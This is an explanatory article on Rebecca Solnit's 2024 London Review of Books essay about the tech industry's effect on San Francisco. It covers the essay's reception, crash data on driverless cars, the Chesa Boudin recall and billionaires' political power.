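# Rebecca Solnit's "In the Shadow of Silicon Valley"

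## What is the essay, and who read it?

*In the Shadow of Silicon Valley* is an essay by the American writer Rebecca Solnit about what the technology industry has done to San Francisco. The London Review of Books, a British literary and political magazine, published it on 8 February 2024 (volume 46, number 3), and the magazine's website adds the subtitle "Losing San Francisco". Solnit argues that the industry has isolated San Franciscans from one another and given a few very rich people unaccountable power over the city. In May 2024 she read the essay on the magazine's podcast, and the magazine advertised the reading as a eulogy for the old city and a dissection of the dystopia replacing it.

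Solnit grew up near San Francisco and has lived in the city since 1980. Her books cover art, landscape, ecology, politics and gender, and San Francisco is a recurring subject. *World Thinkers Rebecca Solnit*, a profile in the British monthly *Prospect*, ranks her among the most "eloquent and prescient" critics of the tech industry's effect on the city.

### Solnit's earlier writing on tech and the city

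By 2024 Solnit had been making versions of this case for more than two decades. She and the photographer Susan Schwartzenberg published *Hollow City* in 2000, during the dot-com boom, when San Francisco landlords were evicting tenants to make room for better-paid ones. The book focused mainly on the city's artists. Gazetteer SF's *Memories of overdevelopment* (2026) recounts that Solnit took the phrase "delivered vacant" from apartment listings and applied it to San Francisco as a whole. She also compared the boom with the urban renewal of the 1950s, which had wiped out one neighbourhood, the largely Black Fillmore district. The dot-com evictions affected artists across the city.

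She returned to the subject in two pieces for the Diary column of the London Review of Books. Both were about the private buses that carried employees of Google, Apple, Facebook and other firms from homes in San Francisco to offices in Silicon Valley, the suburban sprawl some forty miles to the south. One of them, "Google Invades", ran on 7 February 2013. The buses were white, unmarked and free to their passengers, and they loaded at public stops while city buses waited behind them. Solnit saw them as a sign that San Francisco, once the capital of the American West, had become a dormitory for the Valley. Well-paid commuters were competing with everyone else for a small stock of housing. Solnit had sold her apartment to a Google engineer in 2011 and then faced the competition herself at viewings, where dozens of young people turned up with chequebooks and some offered a year's rent in advance.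 Rents had risen by 10 to 135 per cent in the past year, depending on the neighbourhood. Some landlords were using the Ellis Act, a California law that lets an owner evict every tenant in a building and take it off the rental market. She compared the boom to the Gold Rush and to those in the oil and gas towns of Wyoming and North Dakota, where newcomers on high wages push up prices until teachers, mechanics and firefighters can no longer afford to stay.

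"Get Off the Bus", which the London Review of Books published on 20 February 2014, is a report from the protests that followed. Demonstrators had blockaded buses on 9 December 2013 and again on 21 January 2014. On the afternoon of the second blockade, the city's transport agency held a hearing on a pilot scheme that would charge the companies a dollar each time a bus used a public stop. Solnit pointed out that a motorist who pulls into one risks a $271 fine. In a leaked memo, Google had suggested what its employees might say at the hearing. The diary's new argument is about how the industry sees itself. Solnit wrote that tech workers could not understand why locals disliked them, because they believed they belonged to the counterculture. She answered that Silicon Valley had grown out of military contracts and publicly funded research, and that some of its leaders now talked of leaving the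 state behind altogether through seasteading, which means building settlements at sea beyond the reach of any government. A tech worker in San Francisco wrote to the magazine to dispute her account of the housing shortage, and another reader asked whom she counted as a San Franciscan.

Much of the 2024 essay is therefore familiar. The silent cafés full of Apple screens and the idea that California had been an edge and was now a centre are both already in the 2013 diary. The main difference is that in 2013 too many people were fighting to get into San Francisco, whereas in 2024 Solnit describes empty offices and shops, and residents who avoid one another even where the streets are still full. She calls this retreat from strangers and shared public places "the great withdrawal". It has a precedent outside the bus diaries, in an August 2013 diary listed on the London Review of Books' *Rebecca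 Solnit* page, where she dated a change in human character to around June 1995, shortly before most people had the internet and mobile phones. The 2024 essay combines that older worry about attention and solitude with her worry about the city.

Solnit's targets are also wealthier than those in the bus diaries. The people in the diaries are mostly employees, and owners appear only in passing, as when Larry Ellison of Oracle takes over some piers and a few unnamed "lords" dream of artificial islands. In 2024 she names individual billionaires and lists their houses and political donations. Driverless cars are a new subject in her LRB writing on the city, but she had already argued in a Guardian column that public transport is better than the self-driving car. Brasuell (2016) summarised that column in *Rebecca Solnit*.

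### San Francisco in 2023

Before the Covid-19 pandemic San Francisco, the city Solnit describes, had the strongest office market in the United States. By late 2023 it had the weakest of the fourteen largest, with about 28 per cent of its office space vacant in the third quarter, according to *Without Decisive Action, San Francisco’s Commercial Office Market Has a Looong Road* (2023), a study by SPUR, a local planning and policy organisation. Tech firms had found it easy to let people work from home, and many employees never returned to the office. Occupy SF's *Doom, but not loop* (2024) reports that Salesforce, a software company and the city's largest private employer, cut its office space from 1.6 million square feet to 900,000 in 2023. In the spring of 2024 the city's biggest office landlord said that New York was "basically back" on peak office days, while San Francisco was still at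 45 or 50 per cent.

Commentators called the danger a "doom loop". Companies give up their leases, office buildings lose value, and the city collects less tax. It then has to cut services, which gives more people and businesses a reason to leave, and the cycle repeats. The first steps had clearly happened by 2023. Whether the later ones would follow was still disputed, and the wider economy gave some reason to doubt it. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2024) found tech layoffs continuing in early 2024, but put unemployment at only 3.8 per cent. Solnit uses the phrase in her essay, but her argument doesn't depend on it. She blames the layoffs and the industry's embrace of remote work for the empty downtown, but says "a kind of shrinking from human contact" has affected the city's mood more.

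Driverless taxis arrived in the middle of this. On 10 August 2023 the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, allowed Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, to charge fares for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel (CPUC, 2023). An earlier CPUC permit had let Cruise sell rides in thirty cars on selected streets between ten at night and six in the morning. Both companies could now run paid rides across the whole city, day and night (Bloomberg, *Google's Waymo, Cruise Get Nod to Expand San Francisco Robotaxis*, 2023).

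Opinion in the city was split. Waymo said more than 100,000 people were on its waiting list, while the fire chief raised safety concerns at a hearing a few days before the vote (TTNews, 2023). In October a Cruise car dragged a woman about twenty feet after another car knocked her down, and Cruise took all 950 of its cars off the road. By the time Solnit's essay appeared, the driverless taxis on the streets were Waymo's.

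### From driverless cars to the "left edge"

The essay, as printed in the London Review of Books, opens with Solnit riding her bicycle beside a car whose steering wheel turns by itself. She moves from the driverless car, with no one inside to meet her eye, to self-service tills and automated phone lines, then to loneliness, and then to the small shops and cafés where San Franciscans used to talk to people they had not planned to meet. She then traces the city's history from the Gold Rush and the railroad barons through the Zen Centre and the early gay and lesbian movement to the shuttle buses, after which, she says, Silicon Valley had "fully annexed" the city. She describes the half-empty towers downtown and turns to San Francisco's reputation for crime. Her main example is the killing of the tech executive Bob Lee in April 2023, which prominent figures in the industry blamed on lax policing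 until prosecutors charged another tech entrepreneur. She goes on to discuss homelessness and the rich donors behind the recall of the district attorney, Chesa Boudin (a recall is a vote, triggered by petition, on removing an elected official before the term ends). The longest part is about billionaires, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel, whose power Solnit calls "a kind of feudalism", meaning rule by a few people who are accountable to no one. After passages on Airbnb and digital surveillance, she discusses Flannery Associates, an investor group that had quietly bought about 50,000 acres of farmland in Solano County, north-east of San Francisco, to build a new city. The essay ends with a lament for the place she used to be proud of.

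That lament rests on a contrast between an edge and a centre. Solnit writes that San Francisco and its region were once "the left edge of America", a pun on California's place on the map and the Bay Area's place in national politics. People who did not fit in elsewhere could go there and try new ideas far from the institutions those ideas threatened. She lists the environmental movement, experimental poetry, Harvey Milk and gay rights, the Native American occupation of Alcatraz Island, Cesar Chavez's farmworkers in San Jose and the Black Panthers in Oakland. The region is still a laboratory, she says, but "we're no longer an edge; we're a global power centre". Experiments in a power centre affect everyone, including people with no say in them, while those on the edge mostly affect people who chose to join.

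The history in her own essay complicates this picture. The railroad barons who made San Francisco their base in the nineteenth century monopolised transport across the West, and one of them founded the university from which Silicon Valley sprang. In the 2013 diary she had called the city the capital of the West from the Gold Rush until some point in the twentieth century. Solnit therefore knows that San Francisco was a centre of power long before Google. She answers briefly that the city always held profiteers as well as dreamers, and "until recently there was room for all of them". If so, she is mourning the loss of that room, and her argument depends more on the cost of housing than the contrast suggests. Gazetteer SF identifies a different weakness, noting that each of the movements on her list began as resistance to a conservative turn in the city or the country. On that view, the radicals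 were the city's opposition rather than its whole character, and San Francisco now lacks a counterculture.

### Who passed it on

The essay was online before the date on the issue. By the morning of 6 February, the link blogger Roland Tanglao had copied out the passage on Airbnb and the closing lament in *Rebecca Solnit · In the Shadow of Silicon Valley* (Tanglao, 2024) and told readers to read the whole essay. The same day, Pat Kane's Daily Alternative, a British politics and culture site, ran long extracts under the heading *San Francisco was the left edge of America*. It said that Solnit "writes beautifully" and picked out the driverless cars and the vanished shops.

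Over the next two weeks the essay spread mainly through newsletters and recommendation sites, and readers focused on different parts of it. The editors of Longreads, which recommends long-form journalism, presented it as a piece about inequality and about crime among the tech elite, and chose the paragraphs on the fraudsters Sam Bankman-Fried and Elizabeth Holmes. Mark Hurst, who runs the consultancy Creative Good, focused on shop closures. Hurst (2024), in *The gaping void in San Francisco, New York, and Cambridge*, called the essay "searing" and compared the losses it describes with the closing of a fish market in Cambridge, Massachusetts, after more than a century, and of a Manhattan sandwich shop, open since 1929, in March 2021. He blamed Big Tech money for all of it. The comparison shows that the feeling of loss is not limited to San Francisco, but it also weakens the case for a local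 cause, and by Hurst's own account many of the New York closures were related to the pandemic.

Praise also came from inside the technology business. Tim O'Reilly, whose company publishes technical books and training, and his co-writer Peyton Joyce discussed the essay in their newsletter *Rethinking progress* (2024), in a section titled "An elegy for San Francisco". They used it to support their argument that innovation counts as progress only when people share what it produces. They agreed with Solnit that excessive tech wealth had warped the city, but added that conditions there were not as bad as people made out. The travel writer Jodi Ettenberg included the essay in her February reading in *The Curious About Everything Newsletter #36* (2024), calling it an "alarming read". A long-time San Jose resident with children working in tech in San Francisco commented on the newsletter that the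 essay "hits home".

There is no known journal article that discusses the essay. The closest thing to an academic response is *a new heaven and a new earth*, a post by Willard McCarty (2024) to Humanist, a long-running email list for scholars who use computers in the humanities. McCarty, the list's editor and an emeritus professor at King's College London, recommended the essay to anyone inclined to think that digital technology had improved things without qualification. He wrote that he had always tried to keep clear of the industry's "bad boys and girls" but now doubted that a scholar could do so in good conscience.

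Open criticism was rarer, and the one clearly hostile review on record is rwblog's *The Old Cyberpunk Vision of a World of Neoliberal Corporations Run Amok* (2024), a post in a personal newsletter. Its writer found the essay "crotchety" and thought that Solnit had overestimated the companies' power, since states set the terms on which they operate. The writer compared Apple's 2023 operating income of $114 billion with the $225.9 billion in California's general fund, and added that Apple has no army. But this compares a profit with a budget, and it does not address Solnit's more local complaint about donors in city elections. The post's smaller objections are stronger. Solnit calls driving a cooperative activity, but the writer, who walks in San Francisco, described drivers who push through crossings while people are still on them. Solnit also mocks the Salesforce Tower as a monument to hubris,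 and the writer recalled that people once said much the same of the Transamerica Pyramid, which San Franciscans now treat as an icon.

The LRB printed two letters, both about driverless cars. Altogether, this is a modest response for a writer of Solnit's standing, and most of it consists of recommendations with long quotations, by people who did not set out to check her claims. The first bus diary seems to have made a stronger impression locally. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, was still recalling it in January 2014, almost a year after it appeared. The 2024 essay resurfaced in the city at the start of 2026, when Gazetteer SF marked the twenty-fifth anniversary of *Hollow City* and read the essay as a picture of the bleak future Solnit had predicted in the book.

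## Has technology made people in San Francisco withdraw from one another?

Solnit thinks it has, beginning with the loss of small everyday encounters. When a company automates a job, its customers lose a person they used to deal with. Her examples include toll booths, airport check-in desks and, most recently, driverless cars. Online shopping also takes trade away from small shops, where people found company. The grocer in her old neighbourhood had a wall of photographs from the shop's annual barbecue and let elderly locals pay at the end of the month. Phones and delivery apps make it easy to avoid the people who remain. Solnit quotes Andrew Callaway, a San Francisco gig worker, who recalled in 2016 that plenty of customers told him to leave their food at the door. Eventually, she argues, strangers stop acknowledging one another at all. She thinks this harms democracy, which she believes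 depends partly on living among people unlike oneself and feeling some connection with them.

Solnit offers that last step as a long-held belief and gives no evidence for it. The earlier steps are easier to check. She admits that she now avoids small exchanges with strangers in San Francisco because so many people flinch. If others do the same, one person's withdrawal can lead to another's, and the pattern may continue without much help from technology.

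### Eyes on the street

To explain what a city loses this way, Solnit turns to Jane Jacobs, whose *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961) attacked the city planning of its day. Jacobs argued that people keep a street safe by using it and watching it, which she called "eyes on the street". Shopkeepers stand in their doorways, neighbours look out of windows, and customers come and go, without anyone organising it. Solnit says San Francisco still has pedestrians, but they are looking at their phones and might film a crime or not notice it. Jacobs's idea also implies that a street becomes less safe when a shop closes, since shopkeepers were among the people watching.

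Much of this comes from Solnit's August 2013 diary in the London Review of Books, "In the Day of the Postman", which is mainly about time. Solnit describes life before the internet as having two poles, solitude and communion, and says that constant messaging keeps people in the shallows between them, neither properly alone nor properly together. She also writes that anyone who speaks to a stranger in the Bay Area is likely to get a puzzled, slightly pained look, "at least among the white middle class", whereas in New Orleans people sit out in front of their houses and greet passers-by with endearments. The diary makes her point about democracy too, but gives technology more credit. She says email, Facebook and Twitter helped to organise the Seattle protests of 1999, the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street, but insists that the protests themselves still took place "between bodies in public".

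Solnit (2026) reissued the 2013 essay in her newsletter this October, in *We're Breaking Up*, and noted that "the bygone things are just more bygone". Hugh Cunningham, one of the essay's first readers, had doubted that those things ever existed. In a September 2013 letter to the magazine, he cited Victorians who had the same complaint, including George Eliot, who mourned "Old Leisure" in 1859, and W.R. Greg, who thought in 1875 that speed was the main feature of modern life. Cunningham's examples are good, but nearly all of them are about hurry, so they weaken Solnit's claim about time more than her claim about strangers.

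### What Solnit saw and what anyone measured

Solnit's evidence that people in San Francisco have withdrawn from one another is mostly what she has seen in 44 years of walking around the city, including silent cafés, averted eyes, and fewer odd little shops. She is an experienced observer, but the essay contains no survey of San Franciscans and no count of how often they talk to one another.

Solnit's figures are national. One source is a 2023 advisory on loneliness by Vivek Murthy, then the US surgeon general. She reports that Murthy named the internet, smartphones and social media among the causes, and that one of his examples of harm was technology that "displaces in-person engagement". This supports her view that technology makes people withdraw, but she cites no estimate from him of how much each cause contributes. Loneliness also differs from avoiding strangers, since someone with close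 friends and a big family can ignore everyone on the bus without being lonely.

The other figure comes from the American Booksellers Association, the trade body for independent bookshops, which compete with Amazon. According to the association, the movement of money to Amazon "displaced 136,000 shops" with 1.1 billion square feet of space in 2021. The wording suggests an estimate of how many ordinary shops Amazon's sales would have supported, including some that closed and others that never opened, rather than a count of closures in one year. The average shop in the estimate would be about 8,100 square feet, far bigger than a corner grocery like the one Solnit describes. The figure is good evidence that Amazon took a great deal of trade from physical shops, but it can't show how many such groceries San Francisco lost, or why.

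Solnit accepts that Covid made isolation worse but says that tech had already done away with many of the ways people used to mingle. Her 2013 essay supports this, because she recorded the pained looks and the diners staring at their phones more than six years before the first lockdown. It doesn't show how much worse things became after 2020, and some of her newer examples have both causes. In April 2023, for example, a food magazine reported that San Francisco cafés were taking out tables and chairs, partly because people were using the cafés as free offices. The pandemic had sent those people home from work, and the industry's software allowed them to keep working remotely.

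Solnit compares San Francisco with New Orleans, where people have the same phones and can also order from Amazon. In the 2024 essay she adds that small exchanges with strangers seem more welcome "even in New York City". If people in those cities are more open to one another, the devices alone can't explain San Francisco. The difference might be the number of tech workers, the amount of remote work, or local manners older than either. Solnit also suggests that the sight of so many homeless people may have made others reluctant to go out. Technology is very probably part of the explanation, but nobody has measured how large a part, and the evidence that people in San Francisco have withdrawn at all is largely Solnit's own account.

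### Nobody to wave at

Driverless cars are much better documented. Solnit first objects to the word "autonomous", because she sees driving as "a co-operative social activity" in which people wave each other through, shout, and look for a sign that the other person has seen them. San Francisco Airport has signs telling pedestrians to make eye contact before they cross, which they can't do with a driverless car. She once waited beside one that stopped at a yellow light, then rolled into the junction and stopped again when the light turned red, confusing everyone around it.

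Solnit's worst case is the Cruise crash of October 2023. The car did not detect the injured woman underneath it and dragged her while carrying out what Solnit calls a rote "pullover manoeuvre", a routine for getting to the side of the road. It did not respond to the rescuers, and they had to lift it off her. Cruise's taxi business never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

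Solnit also reports that firefighters had seen driverless cars try to park on their hoses, and that in June 2023 one kept emergency vehicles from reaching the victims of a shooting. Because there was no driver to shout at, the only way to get anything done was to contact the company. An interviewee told UnHerd in 2023 that "street guerrillas" were disabling the cars by placing traffic cones on them.

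### The two letters

In "Better without Humans", a letter published in the London Review of Books on 4 April 2024, Avital Balwit compares the Cruise crash with the 42,915 deaths on American roads in 2021, of which drunk driving accounted for 13,384 and distracted driving for 3,522. Balwit asks how many people human drivers had dragged, and how far, and why that shouldn't appal us just as much. Balwit accepts Solnit's scepticism about corporate motives and her picture of a divided city, but doesn't think they show that the industry's products are bad, arguing that driverless cars will save lives, shorten commutes and free parking lots for housing.

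The letter is signed with only a name and a city. Two months later, *25-year-old Anthropic employee says she may only have 3 years left* (Royle, 2024) identified Balwit as chief of staff at Anthropic, an AI company. It is not clear whether she had started the job by April. Anthropic doesn't make cars, but Royle mentions that Google was one of its backers, and Google's parent company owns Waymo. LRB readers might have wanted to know that, though it doesn't affect the numbers.

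Solnit mentions the claim that driverless cars would let disabled people get about without relying on anyone else, but says that saving on drivers' wages is a more convincing motive. Jan Grue, writing from Oslo, agreed in a letter of 6 June 2024, printed beneath the essay on the London Review of Books website. He argued that much of this technology is "actively ableist" because its makers imagine a customer who is not disabled. A taxi driver can also fasten the straps that hold a wheelchair in place, and a company that removes the driver removes that help.

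Other disabled people have wanted what Grue distrusts. At a federal hearing in 2016, advocates from the American Council of the Blind and the National Federation of the Blind spoke with excitement about travelling without any assistance. That may be possible for a blind passenger who can find the door, but a wheelchair user may need help every time. This is awkward for Solnit as well as for the companies, because she wants to keep some human contact that other people can't avoid and would rather do without.

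### Could deaths settle it in 2024?

Balwit wrote that the limited data showed far fewer deaths per mile for driverless cars than for human drivers. It is possible to check roughly whether anyone could have known that. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, according to Waymo, whose figure is for 2022. Divide Balwit's 42,915 deaths by that distance, and the human rate is about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's researchers had 7.1 million driverless miles to work with for the comparison they published in 2024, so that is a fair stand-in for the distance at the time of the essay:

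7.1 million miles × 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles ≈ 0.1 deaths

At the human rate, one would expect about a tenth of a death over 7.1 million miles. Fleets as dangerous as ordinary drivers would have had about a 91 per cent chance of killing nobody over that distance. Trebling the mileage to allow for Cruise and the others still gives only about 0.3 expected deaths. A record with no deaths would have proved almost nothing, and a single death over 7.1 million miles would have meant a rate ten times the human one. Balwit put the number of deaths at between one and eleven, depending on the definition of "autonomous", but the looser definitions include other cars, whose miles would also have to be counted. In April 2024 nobody could use deaths to support the claim. The cars would have had to drive about 224 million miles without a death before anyone could be reasonably confident that they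 were safer than the average driver.

### Crash records since then

Researchers get round this by counting injuries, which are far more common. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. The paper passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, but it is Waymo's own research. The company now applies the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. By Waymo's count, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

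The best check from outside Waymo is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Axios called the study independent in *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). That is fair, although Waymo supplied the mileage data and its website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Safety Research Partners".

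The researchers had difficulty comparing driverless cars with human drivers because companies have to report every scrape, while ordinary drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes from the companies' reports for 2021 to 2024, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives Waymo's rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

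The two sets of results agree overall and disagree about San Francisco:

| Waymo compared with human drivers | All crashes worth reporting, 2021–24 (IIHS) | Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more (small sample) | 84% fewer |
| All cities studied | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

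Part of the gap exists because one column counts dents and the other counts injuries. Another part comes from the figures for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is the same as its average everywhere. Its estimate for human drivers there is 6.71, more than three times the figure for Phoenix, after adjustments for unreported injuries and for the busier streets where its cars drive. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure for the city may come from inconsistencies in what people report to the police. Either way, Waymo's cars look safer than human drivers in San Francisco, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

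These results partly answer Solnit's worry about eye contact. Pedestrians and cyclists may miss being waved through, but they seem to be safer around Waymo's cars. Waymo counts seven crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, where human drivers would have had about 93, and nine involving cyclists instead of 65. The IIHS researchers also found that the cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than cars driven by people. One would expect the opposite if their odd behaviour regularly confused the drivers behind them.

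The IIHS researchers counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, but the company never disclosed its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate to check whether this holds for its cars too. Balwit was defending driverless cars in general, but the good results come from one operator. The human average is also a modest standard, because it includes the drunk drivers mentioned in Balwit's letter. Waymo says it would be hard to compare its cars with sober drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive.

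Crash statistics don't cover Solnit's complaint about the emergency services, because a car that stops in a fire engine's path can do harm by delaying it without hitting anything. Crash rates are also irrelevant to her question about who gave the companies permission to use the streets as a laboratory. The state did, against the wishes of city officials, and San Francisco sued. UnHerd's interviewee pointed out that one of the state commissioners had previously been a lawyer for Cruise.

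### Buses instead

Solnit has always disliked the driverless car mainly for reasons other than safety. In her Guardian column of 6 April 2016, she joked that she already owned a fleet of them. As Brasuell recounts, she meant buses, streetcars, trains and ferries, which have one driver for every 50 or 500 people and let everyone else read or look out of the window. She argued that climate change called for more public transport and less private transport, while the tech companies were trying to preserve the private car.

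Alissa Walker replied the same week in Gizmodo's *This Is the Totally Wrong Way to Think About Self-Driving Cars*. Like Solnit, she wanted most cars gone, but she disagreed about what was to blame. She argued that most of these companies were trying to reduce car ownership, and that the smartphone had done more than almost anything to help people get around a city without a car. Solnit herself had praised the apps that show when the next bus is coming. Walker, who also reported the blind advocates' testimony, thought a city could have both driverless cars and better buses.

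Ten years later, Walker looks right about ownership, at least in San Francisco, where people hail Waymos rather than buy them. But Solnit was objecting to cars that carry one party at a time, and Waymos still do that. When she wrote the 2024 essay, most of the driverless cars she saw had no passengers. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 82 million miles in the Bay Area. Crash reports don't record how the passengers would otherwise have travelled, so we can't tell from them whether the result has been fewer private cars or emptier buses.

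## Are billionaires incompatible with democracy, as the essay says?

Solnit's argument that they are takes up a single sentence of the essay, which begins: "You can't really be in favour of both democracy and billionaires." With her two reasons set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Democracy requires that people have an equal opportunity to take part.
2. Extreme wealth gives its holders enormous advantages, with little accountability.
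3. Therefore nobody can consistently favour both democracy and billionaires.

Solnit's conclusion also depends on the assumption that a democracy cannot take away the advantages and leave the fortunes alone, which she doesn't defend. The first premise has to be read loosely too, because retired people have more time for politics than shift workers do, and a well-known essayist has more readers than someone who writes to the council. Solnit presumably means that the gap between citizens must not become too wide, and most of her evidence that it is too wide comes from San Francisco.

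### Crime and the killing of Bob Lee

Solnit uses Bob Lee's death in April 2023 as her example of how the tech industry's leaders think about crime. Elon Musk suggested that San Francisco released violent offenders almost immediately. The venture capitalist Matt Ocko blamed Chesa Boudin, whom voters had removed as district attorney ten months earlier. Police then arrested Nima Momeni, a tech entrepreneur who had been with Lee that night. A jury convicted him of murder in December 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 16 years to life on 10 November 2026, according to *Bob Lee's killer, Nima Momeni, gets 16 years to life* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026).

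The case shows that powerful people guessed wrong in public, but it doesn't show that they hold power. Solnit was right, though, that the city's reputation was worse than its record on violence. At the time of the verdict, SFist (2024), a local news site, reported that San Francisco was about to record its lowest homicide rate in 64 years. Boudin's opponents can claim some credit because a tougher prosecutor had replaced him, but homicides also fell across the country that year.

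Solnit goes too far in calling one map "made-up." Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, held it up during a televised debate in November 2023 as a map of human excrement in San Francisco. The city logs complaints about waste in the street, and the campaign group OpenTheBooks had already mapped several years of them. DeSantis's map looked much like that one, so it doesn't seem to have been invented. It was still misleading, because the city's category includes animal waste and years of accumulated dots will cover almost any city.

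### What $7 million bought

The recall of Boudin in June 2022 is better evidence, because it involved money and a vote. Solnit says that donors gave $7 million to remove him, 80 per cent of it in sums of $50,000 or more. Her figures hold up. Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site, sorted the donations on both sides about two weeks before the vote:

| Size of donation | For the recall | Against the recall |
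|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $270,000 (4%) | $508,000 (19%) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $416,000 (7%) | $1,014,900 (37%) |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | $766,000 (12%) | $507,000 (19%) |
| $50,000 and more | $4,764,000 (77%) | $684,000 (25%) |

The main recall committee boasted of more than 1,000 donors, 80 per cent of whom had given less than $250, according to the radio company Audacy. Most donors did give little, but a few people supplied most of the money.

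Solnit is less reliable on who those people were. She names two billionaires, William Oberndorf and David Sacks, as funders of the successful campaign. Oberndorf, an investor and Republican donor, gave more than $650,000, according to KQED. Sacks, a former PayPal executive, gave $75,000 in all, according to 48 Hills, but SFist (2021) reported that his first $25,000 went to an earlier recall petition, which failed. Almost two-thirds of the campaign's money came through one political committee, Neighbors for a Better San Francisco, which got most of its own funds from people in investment or property, so this was not simply the tech industry's campaign. The committee's biggest donor was a property company run by a local Democrat. Boudin's largest individual backer, though, was the tech billionaire Chris Larsen, who gave $115,000.

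The money mattered most at the petition stage. The first petition, led by a former Republican candidate for mayor, fell short of the roughly 51,000 signatures it needed. The second collected more than 83,000. Mission Local reported that its organisers paid a company $977,000 to gather signatures, and that the gatherers earned $10 for each one. Andrea Shorter, a leader of the second drive, said it succeeded because Democrats ran it and because many people thought Boudin was soft on crime. She may be partly right. The leadership and the budget changed together, so we can't separate their effects by comparing the two petitions, but few groups of ordinary residents could have found nearly a million dollars for a second try.

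Then 122,588 of the 222,765 people who voted on the question, or 55 per cent, chose to remove Boudin. *State Election Law* (2023), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that this was a legitimate majority that had turned against his approach. Reported thefts had risen sharply in 2021, and attacks on elderly Asian Americans had caused an uproar. The comment adds that more people voted to remove him than had elected him, but its figure of 68,575 votes for him in 2019 counts only first preferences in a ranked-choice election, so the actual gap is smaller.

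Boudin would have kept his job if about 11,200 people had voted the other way. Nobody has shown whether the recall campaign's extra advertising persuaded that many. More money doesn't guarantee a win. Joel Engardio, a city supervisor who had supported Boudin's recall, faced his own recall in 2025. SFist (2025) reported in May that he had four times as much money as his opponents, including large donations from tech founders, but voters removed him in September.

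The recall therefore supports only a narrower version of Solnit's second premise. Rich donors could force San Francisco to vote on Boudin, but they could not decide the result. They also faced little accountability. KQED reported that Neighbors agreed in August 2024, more than two years after the election, to pay a fine of nearly $54,000 for failing to report $100,833 in spending on the recall. Yet California adopted the recall in 1911 to fight the political power of big companies, above all the Southern Pacific Railroad, which belonged to the railroad barons in Solnit's essay.

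### Peter Thiel's way out

Solnit also attacks a set of beliefs, and her main example is Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. She quotes two sentences from *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay he wrote for the online journal Cato Unbound. In one he opposes "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". In the other he writes, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," and Solnit adds that he didn't choose democracy.

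Thiel argues that majorities will not vote for freedom, by which he mainly means freedom from taxes and government control. He had tried to win people over as a student at Stanford and felt that he had achieved little. The bailouts after the 2008 financial crisis ended his remaining hope. He wrote that the 1920s were the last decade in which an American could be optimistic about politics. He argued that "capitalist democracy" had since become a contradiction in terms because more people were on welfare and women had gained the vote, and he considered both groups hard for libertarians to win over. After an outcry he wrote that he didn't want to take the vote from anyone, but had "little hope that voting will make things better".

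His remedy was to escape from politics through technology. He discussed the internet, where the escape might be imaginary, and outer space, which he thought was decades away. Between the two he placed seasteading, the settling of the ocean. He gave money to the Seasteading Institute, as Cavanaugh (2011) notes in an interview with him for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The institute's founder, Patri Friedman, believed that a few working settlements at sea would do more for liberty than any amount of persuasion, because existing governments would have to compete with them for residents.

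Solnit's quotations are accurate, and her summary of Thiel's choice is fair, though she leaves out that he was proposing to leave democratic government, not to seize it. He never left, and his political spending since 2009 supports her argument better than his plans to build at sea do. He spent about $15 million on J.D. Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and Vance is now vice president.

The two agree that great private wealth and majority rule are in tension, but they disagree about which should give way.

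### Four billionaires and the rest

Solnit then lists other ways billionaires try to escape. Larry Ellison owns 98 per cent of the Hawaiian island of Lanai. Mark Zuckerberg has a 1,400-acre compound with an underground bunker on Kauai, another Hawaiian island. Thiel wanted a retreat in New Zealand, but the authorities there rejected his plans, which suggests that governments can sometimes still restrain billionaires.

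She also says that Bill Gates has his own island in Belize. Websites about luxury property often make this claim, usually naming Grand Bogue Caye, but no known deed or statement from Gates supports it.

Houses and bunkers show something about how these men want to live, but they are weak evidence about democracy. Stronger evidence comes from cases where one man could affect many people who had no vote on what he did. Musk bought Twitter, and his company's satellites gave him a say in how Ukraine could fight a war. Zuckerberg runs networks on which much of the world gets its news. Thiel put $10 million into the lawsuit that bankrupted Gawker, a news site that had outed him as gay. Ellison is the landlord of nearly a whole island.

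However, four men chosen for their notoriety prove very little about billionaires in general. The world has more than 2,500 billionaires, and most of them don't own a social network or a satellite company. Most don't share Thiel's politics either. Larsen paid to keep Boudin in office, and Solnit herself credits Marc Benioff of Salesforce with giving $30 million to study homelessness.

Solnit's examples are meant to make readers angry at how particular men have behaved, but her argument would be just as strong if they had all behaved well. If extreme wealth gives unfair advantages, a generous billionaire has them too. Larsen and Oberndorf were on opposite sides of the recall, and each could still spend more on it than thousands of other residents combined. Disagreement among the rich may protect the public from any one of them, but it doesn't give everyone else an equal opportunity to take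 part.

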